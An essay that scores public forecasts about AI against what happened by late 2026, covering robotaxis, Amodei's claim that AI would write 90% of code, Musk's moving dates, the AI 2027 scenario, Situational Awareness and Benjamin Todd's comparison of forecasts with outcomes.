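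Brooks's clearest error is about robotaxis. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By 2024, eight years early, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". Brooks labels the prediction "hemming and hawing" instead of wrong, because staff can advise the cars remotely and because the cars don't always stop where he asks. He believed in January that a car needed remote advice every few miles.

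Figures from California's regulator point to much less remote help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars about 162,000 times in 33 million miles, which is once every 200 miles or about four times per hundred rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The figure may leave out help given to moving cars, but a passenger in San Francisco can hire a taxi with no driver, so "not met" is the fairer verdict. Brooks avoids a miss here by narrowing the meaning of "driverless", much as Kurzweil stretched the meaning of words to turn misses into successes.

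Brooks (2026) doesn't always interpret his predictions in his own favor. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count taxis with remote help as driverless when judging his prediction that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He then declared the prediction correct 18 months before it was due. He is probably right, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities in a year for the prediction to fail.

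Brooks has remained too pessimistic about self-driving cars. In January 2023 he called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, though nobody can check that prediction yet. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. By December such taxis, called Cybercabs, were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Brooks also warned in January 2024 that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024). Nearly three years later, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in one quarter, mostly on infrastructure for AI.

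### Capability and deployment

Brooks attributes most failed predictions to people confusing different speeds of development and deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, that software then usually takes twenty years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer still. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. He rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012, and in 2026 robotaxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

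Waymo fits this account well. It had a working service in 2020, about when the executives had predicted that some company would, and six years later it gives a few rides for every hundred that Lyft does. Some of the delay comes from regulators, who did not approve a large expansion in California until August 2026. Some comes from safety problems. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several incidents and began to return at the end of July. The economics also remain poor. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no passenger, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion. Liability can also keep a working machine off the market. By Cringely's account, Caterpillar had a self-driving harvester in the mid-1990s, but its lawyers would not let the company sell it.

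Musk can't use the same defence. In 2019 he allowed for slow regulators, saying that Tesla would not get approval everywhere at once. But his cars needed a human supervisor until 2026, so the capability itself was more than five years late. Ford never reached the stage of seeking customers, and it closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Radiology falls between Waymo and Tesla. Programs that read one kind of scan well arrived roughly when Hinton expected, but hospitals adopted them slowly, and no program could do the rest of a radiologist's job.

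If deployment is the slow part, forecasts should be more accurate, or at least err in both directions, when a result needs no factory, licence or customer. Most of the cases fit this pattern. Go, the Putnam and the history essay needed only a working program, and experts' dates for them were about right or much too late. Laundry and Angry Birds are exceptions, since AI missed the forecast dates for both, though no regulator stood in the way. Brooks's robotaxi forecast is another exception, since it was about deployment and its date was too late. These cases are famous, and a systematic sample might show a weaker pattern.

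One of Brooks's readers asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that every generation makes the "this time is different" mistake. His warning is fair but doesn't answer the question, and his figure of twenty years for software looks too high for anything people can open in a web browser. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Rebuilding a hospital or a company around such a program takes much longer, so a forecaster who predicts that AI will "transform work" needs to say whether they mean that people will use it or that organizations will be rebuilt around it.

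## 2023 to 2025: company heads promise results within months or a few years

After ChatGPT came out, some heads of AI companies began to name deadlines only months away. People can check these predictions much sooner than they could check Good's or Moravec's, but a short deadline doesn't help much if the speaker doesn't explain what to count. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, didn't explain this when he made a famous claim about computer code, and a year later people were still arguing about whether it had come true.

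### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. Its president, Michael Froman, asked whether AI would let people do many more things or leave them idle on a basic income. According to the council's transcript, Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two and used programming as an example because AI was improving fastest there. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it.

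Amodei expected that programmers would still have to decide what an app was for, how to design it, how to fit it to existing code and whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while such tasks remained. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" later, but he gave no date.

The deadline for the 90% claim was 10 September 2025, six months after the talk. The twelve-month claim cannot be scored, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen, as Minsky had in 1961 about machines surpassing people. Amodei gave no probability for either claim. A few minutes earlier, however, he had said he was 70 or 80% confident of a bigger one, that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields within two to four years. The deadline for that claim is in 2029.

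Amodei also didn't specify whose code he meant, and reporters assumed he meant everyone's. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that AI would soon be writing 90% of "all the code produced". A photo caption in the article dropped the "may" from the twelve-month claim. Fore also reported a rival forecast from Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, that AI could write 20 to 30% of code. It has no date, so it can't be scored either.

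Whichever code he meant, Amodei was predicting a huge increase. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than 25% of his company's new code. At Anthropic the share was in the low single digits until February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). That month Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent, meaning a program that can carry out a task of many steps by itself.

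### An F from Claude, and "absolutely true" from Amodei

In early September 2025, a few days before the deadline, The Information ran a column headlined "Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out". Its reporters had asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a startup that makes an AI data analyst, gave the reporters a similar picture. He could believe that AI wrote 90% of the code for the parts of a website that users see, but thought the share was much lower for the systems behind them. At that point, Krishna's figure of 20 to 30% looked about right.

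Amodei defended the claim that month, saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. At the low end of that range, people write 30% of the code, three times their share at the high end. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

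*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed even this narrower version. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, and 90% on a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. But that share is hard to measure, and few people would take "90 percent of the code" to mean it.

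The article's author had expected the prediction to fail but tried to be fair about the size of the miss. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei thought the most likely time was about four and a half months, and so saw perhaps a 65% chance of it happening within six. On that guess, his Brier score is a poor 0.42. The author expected the merged share to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months.

Redwood Research was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards. He had an incentive to make both his forecast and Anthropic's progress look good, and he never clearly withdrew the words "absolutely true", so journalists repeated them. In the article, Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document and explain how it was measured. It also noted that people often misquote Amodei, especially by leaving out the word "may".

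A claim of "90 percent" implies much more if it refers to work than if it refers to code. If AI did 90% of a programmer's work and the programmer spent all day on the other 10%, output would rise tenfold. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work and takes up none of the programmer's time, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Redwood's author guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, which corresponds to AI doing less than half of the work. The two shares can differ this much because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code that nobody would otherwise have written.

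### The claim in 2026

In January 2026 individual programmers began to report that AI wrote all of their code. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as having submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A researcher at OpenAI had also stopped writing code. Both work for companies that sell coding agents, so they are hardly typical. The same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei gave a timeline for a harder milestone, saying that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's job in six to twelve months. That period ends in January 2027.

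In 2025 John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put Amodei's prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. He was much kinder in *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on the blog on 13 March. He thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of all lines of code by then. But he found Amodei too facile, because AI had not simply taken over the lines that people used to write. People were also using it to make apps and services that would otherwise never have existed.

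Gruber offered no measurements, but his point changes what the percentage means. If programmers write as much code as ever and AI writes ten times that amount, AI's share is 10/11, or 91%, even though nobody has lost any work to it. Amodei gave his figure in an answer about jobs, so a listener would naturally take it to mean that AI was replacing people's work.

Anthropic's numbers fit Gruber's account. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The code not credited to Claude could therefore be up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output (20% of eight), although other automatic tools wrote some of it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It says in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had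 included scripts and experimental code, which is close to what Redwood had suspected seven months after the prediction.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce with no AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By the formula above, a fourfold gain means AI was doing at most 75% of the work.

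By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site, took the figure from the company's application to sell shares to the public. Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had reported 90% in October, after the first version of the application came out. The amended version, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 2 November. Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, so the figure is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview.

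The rest of the world is further behind. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports figures from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. In September 2026 agents wrote the first draft of just over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project), up from 17% in March. These figures don't measure lines of code, and GitHub treats them as a minimum because it can't detect every agent. Agents' pull requests are more likely to change several files (87% against 79%), so their share of lines may be higher, but it would have to be more than twice their share of pull requests to reach 90%.

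The table gives a verdict for each reading of the claim at three dates.

| What "the code" means | September 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Not met | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Not met (about 50%) | Probably not met (over 80% by May) | Met late (over 90%) |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | True by now, but nobody can tell whether it was on time |
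| Useful work | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The evidence for the bottom row in late 2026 is another Anthropic measure, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Leading a piece of work is a stricter standard than doing most of it, so 26% may understate the share of work that Claude mostly does, but it is far below 90%.

Amodei was answering a question about everyone's jobs, and he spoke of "the code" without mentioning Anthropic. A speaker can't narrow a claim afterwards, so the fairest verdict is "not met". If he did mean Anthropic, the verdict is "met late". The share of merged code written by AI there passed 90% no more than about eighteen months after the talk. That gives a lateness ratio of up to 3, a large error for a six-month forecast, but the delay of at most about a year is small compared with the decades by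 which the founders of AI missed. Krishna's figure of 20 to 30% had also begun to look too low.

### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted that AI will overtake people within a year or two. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions* quotes both statements. It is by the researcher Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions every year. By August and September 2026, Musk's predicted date was the end of 2027 or 2028.

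The deadline for Musk's 2024 claim was the end of 2025. Taylor graded it "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. "Not met" seems right, because many of Anthropic's staff still thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025, and programming was one of AI's strongest areas. Someone who thinks the models of late 2026 are smarter than any one person could change the grade to "met late", by about a year. Musk said "probably", which implies a probability above 50%, so his Brier score for the end of 2025 is worse than 0.25.

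The deadline for the 2025 claim is 31 December 2026. This claim is much harder to satisfy, because it fails if any person still does better in even one subject. In mid-2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which problems to work on. Musk also appears to have given up on the claim before its deadline by naming 2027 and 2028. "For sure" amounts to a probability of 100%, so if the claim fails he gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. He also said "for sure" in 2019 about a million robotaxis.

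In the roughly two years between 2024 and September 2026, Musk moved his predicted date back by two or three years. A forecaster can reasonably move a date back when the predicted event hasn't happened, as AI Impacts pointed out, but only if they were unsure of the date to begin with. Someone who was sure of 2026 and now says 2028 should be less sure of the new date, because their earlier certainty proved unreliable.

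### Agents, engineers and jobs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote "may", the prediction cannot be scored. It came closest to being true in programming. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged had been flat for four years but began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. Most other work changed little. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030, up from about 2%.

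Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more definite. According to Fore, he told investors in January 2025 that an AI agent would have the coding and problem-solving abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer" that year. A mid-level engineer can take a vaguely described problem and find a way to solve it, and Anthropic has tracked how often Claude does that. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate was about 26% in November 2025 and 76% in May 2026. These figures suggest a grade of "met late", with a delay of around five months and a ratio of about 1.4. The grade is uncertain because "mid-level" is vague and Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

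Later in 2025 Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for one group of projects at Meta, adding, "And I don't mean autocomplete." He improved on Amodei's claim by specifying whose code he meant and excluding autocomplete, the easiest way to inflate the number. But only Meta has the figures for those projects, so outsiders cannot score his prediction. It has probably come true, or soon will, if AI's share of the code at Meta has grown at anything like the rate it did at Anthropic, where it rose from almost nothing to over 80% in fifteen months.

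The best-known warnings of mass job loss mostly allow more time. In May 2025, Amodei said in interviews that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so his deadline is 2030. Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, said in 2025 that by the next year AI would "probably" do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. His deadline is the end of 2026, but his claim is about what AI can do, so it could come true without anyone being dismissed.

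In 2025 a popular social media account, kimmonismus, predicted that after six more months of improvement an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. The prediction failed completely. It also treated capability and deployment as the same thing, as the car executives had done ten years earlier. Even if the agent were perfect, half of the world's offices would need far longer than six months to buy it, check its security and reorganize their work around it.

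### A dozen claims about 2025

Amodei's and Musk's claims may not be typical, since they are famous partly for being bold. Taylor graded twelve claims about 2025 that were made between 2023 and 2025.

| Who made it | What they expected by the end of 2025 or earlier | Taylor's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of the code | False in the relevant sense |
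| kimmonismus | Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs | False |
| Victor Taelin | AI proves theorems in a computer-checked language as well as Taelin does | False |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize Problem | False |
| chatgpt21 | A score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge | False |
| Testingthewaters | A small model that never stops learning performs like GPT-4 | False |
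| Miles Brundage | AI dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident | Likely false |
| Teortaxes | A model as good as OpenAI's o3 that fits in 256 gigabytes of graphics memory | False, but close |
| Jack Gallagher | Researchers mostly stop using Adam, a standard method for training networks | Partly correct |
| Gary Marcus | No system solves more than four of a set list of hard tasks | Correct |
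| Jessica Taylor | AI still fails at some word puzzles that people find easy | False |

Nine of the twelve predictions overestimated how fast AI would improve. Only Taylor's own was false because it underestimated AI. In 2023 she tried a puzzle that asks for a twenty-word sequence in which certain words repeat a set number of times. She thought models might learn to solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would fail at a similar one. She later wrote that she had not foreseen how much better models would get once companies trained them to reason at length before answering.

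Ten of the claims, including Gallagher's, predicted rapid change, and none of those was fully correct. Two predicted slow progress, and one of them was right. This is limited evidence against the optimists, because Taylor calls her list a "convenience sample", meaning she used claims she happened to come across. She also preferred specific claims about the near future, which are quick to check but, as she points out, come mostly from optimists. Of the people on the list, only Musk and Amodei ran leading AI companies, so it is also a poor guide to how accurate company heads are in general.

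Some of the predictions rated false missed by much more than others. chatgpt21 predicted a score on Humanity's Last Exam about twice the 37.2% that Gemini 3 Pro, the best model Taylor found, achieved. Teortaxes was off by only a few months. He expected the Chinese company DeepSeek to match o3 by the end of September 2025, and it released a model that scored about as well before the end of the year.

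McLau's forecast was among the most extravagant on the list. Its Brier score is 0.36, since no AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. But he missed the date by less than a year, because Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. That proof still doesn't meet the terms of his claim, since Claude is not an OpenAI model and a mathematician was guiding it.

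Some of the predictions for 2026 that Taylor collected but could not yet grade have done better. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. By that spring, one of Anthropic's models could complete software tasks that take a person twelve hours, with a success rate of about 50%. If that rate is good enough, his prediction came true on time. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, his prediction was months too early at most.

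## 2025 and 2026: detailed forecasts fall due, and many prove too slow

Company heads usually name one event and one date, but a few forecasters have described, year by year, what they expect AI to do, what it will cost and how people will respond. Such a forecast contains dozens of claims, many due within a year or two, so people can check much of it long before its final date. By late 2026, several of these forecasts had come at least partly due. Some had overestimated the pace of change, but more had underestimated it, especially in mathematics and revenue.

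### An essay from 2021

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it as a history of the next five years, asking at each step what would plausibly come next. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

| What Kokotajlo predicted | For | What happened | Verdict |
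|---|---|---|---|
| Companies spend over $100 million on training a model and earn it back | 2023 | They did | Met on time |
| The US and China fight over access to chips | 2024 | The fight began in 2022 | Met on time |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse | Not met |
| Developers improve AI by letting it work for longer before it answers | 2025 | They did | Met on time |
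| Models become agents by learning to play games such as *Diplomacy* | 2025 | They learned from mathematics, coding and web research | Not met |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in 2025 | Met on time |
| Political groups retreat into separate online worlds, each with its own AI | 2026 | No sign of it | Not yet due, but very unlikely |

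Kokotajlo did best on the order in which the technology would develop. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to work in teams whose members check one another's output. He called these teams "bureaucracies", and people now call them agents. He thinks he was partly lucky to get the years right.

Kokotajlo did worst on politics. He expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024 onwards and now thinks he was probably wrong, though he isn't sure, because the people who run bot accounts don't publish their results. Collier suggested that he also overestimates how fast things happen in the physical world, as he did with chip factories. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted there would be no self-driving cars. But that prediction was too pessimistic, since Waymo was already running a driverless service near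 Phoenix when he wrote the essay.

A story with this many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If ten details are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Grading each claim separately is therefore fairer than asking whether the whole story came true.

There is also a selection effect, because many people speculated about AI in 2021 and readers remember the essay that turned out well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as a "basically reasonable history" of the following years, but the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was by then writing a sequel with Kokotajlo. The sequel is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill because it became famous before anyone could tell whether it was right.

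### AI 2027 at 65% of its pace

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It includes many figures so that people can check the forecast against events.

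They graded the figures for 2025 themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that pace, events take 1/0.65 times as long as predicted, which is a lateness ratio of about 1.5.

The market value of the leading AI company is an example of this calculation. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two or three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its value grew at between a third and a half of the predicted pace, and the authors put the figure at 44%.

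| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Share of the predicted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| Its annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 116% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About a fifth of the predicted rise |
| Length of coding task that AI can handle | Two different curves | Between the two | 66% or 104% |
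| How much AI speeds up AI research | A steady rise | A similar rise from a lower start | 17% |

(Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figure of 116% follows from a comment by Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, on the blog Second Thoughts, that valuation and revenue averaged 80%.)

The coding-task row has two figures because the forecast's original graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph predicted and 104% as fast as the corrected one. Someone using the model to forecast would want the corrected curve, but readers in 2025 saw the faulty one, so 66% is the fairer score for the public claim.

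The 17% makes the forecast look worse than it was. In April 2025 the authors overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research, and by the end of the year the real speed-up had only reached about the level they had assumed at the start. Kokotajlo replied on Second Thoughts that the forecast had the rate of increase about right but was too high throughout. Even so, anyone who relied on the scenario would have overestimated how much AI was helping researchers.

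The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. It is somewhat reassuring that the authors chose the less flattering method, since they were grading their own work.

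In August 2026 they raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. By then, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had dropped the older predictions, including the failed one about SWE-bench, so part of the rise may come from the change in the list. But events had also caught up with the scenario in some areas. By spring the leading companies were worth close to the $1 trillion in the scenario.

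*AI 2027* described AI agents in 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which was about right. It predicted that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones in mid-2026, and the gap was about seven months. It also predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by then, but there is no sign that it has. The scenario's fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the real leader at the end of 2025 was at most two months ahead. The largest numerical error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as a major national problem.

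### Dates that moved away and came back

Many people took the title to mean that the authors were confident AGI would arrive in 2027. They only thought 2027 was the most likely single year, which is different from the median, the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 5% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the chances add up to 50%.

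The authors' medians have moved a long way in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AI takes over coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI takes over coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
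| August 2026 | AI takes over coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Here AGI means AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. AI has "taken over coding" when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

The authors pushed the dates back in 2025, partly because they had corrected errors in their first model and partly because a trial by the research group METR found that programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put AI's takeover of coding three to five years later than the first model had.

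*The Guardian* then ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that reporters exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. That criticism is fair, but the newspapers were right that the timeline had lengthened, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now more than two years later.

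Within months, the forecast dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding agents. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. In February, using a closely related measure, they had put real-world progress at 17% of the scenario's pace.

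Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. But METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to evidence they should have taken into account months ago.

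AI 2027's forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later and published their reasons each time, whereas Elon Musk has mostly replaced each missed date with a later one. But their dates have shifted so much that any single one deserves little weight. In August, using the same model, Kokotajlo was 90% sure that AI would take over coding by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% sure only by October 2070.

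### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which, like Minsky's "may surpass us", cannot be scored. He also expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that forecast is not yet due.

His revenue prediction can be scored, at least roughly. He expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leo do* (2026) called this his clearest miss, since the best available figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, and the evaluation's wording became milder.

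The reader was right to object. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July. If Aschenbrenner meant the leading AI companies together, he was right to within weeks. If he meant a single company, he was too early, because Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September.

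Aschenbrenner's forecast of huge spending on data centres has held up well. His clearest error was to expect that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade as the leading companies guarded their methods. Chinese companies release many such models, and open models trail the leading ones by only about seven months. The error affects his wider argument that the US should protect its AI secrets to keep a lasting lead. A seven-month lead could still be valuable in an arms race, but if rivals catch up that quickly, secrecy mostly just delays them.

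### Who expected too little

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts were his own and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

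He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
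| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
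| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability succeeds four times in five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both mathematics and programming, so the typical forecast was even further off. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how test scores grow. A score that doubles at regular intervals takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect a score of 10% to reach only about 12% in that time.

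Todd's rule for company leaders implies lateness ratios between 1 and 3. Zuckerberg's claim about engineers fits that range, and so does Amodei's claim about code if he meant code at Anthropic. The rule fails badly for self-driving cars, since the million robotaxis Musk predicted are still not on the road.

The leaders were not always closer to the truth than the superforecasters. If the superforecasters gave their revenue estimate in August 2025, they allowed sixteen months for something that took eleven, a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 0.7. That is a smaller error than promising something in six months and delivering it in twelve.

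The table also contains fewer separate surprises than it has rows. Companies' new methods of training models to reason probably drove the gains in mathematics, programming and long software tasks, and the revenue came largely from selling the resulting models. A forecaster who underestimated those methods would have guessed too low on nearly every row. Todd also had a reason to look for underestimates, since they support his 2025 article. But he also reports the forecast that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

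### A famous problem, expected in 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers had allowed 29 years for something that took less than two, a lateness ratio of about 0.06. The founders' famous errors in the other direction were all proportionally smaller. Alpöge's help with the Riemann proof could hardly account for a gap of 28 years.

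Almost nobody foresaw this. Eric Schmidt was one exception. In July 2025 he predicted that there would be AI mathematicians within a year, and Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd had assumed that having new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath.

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off". But if he was answering the panel's question, he will probably get an excellent Brier score of 0.005, because the Clay institute cannot accept a solution from 2026 by the end of 2027.

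### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

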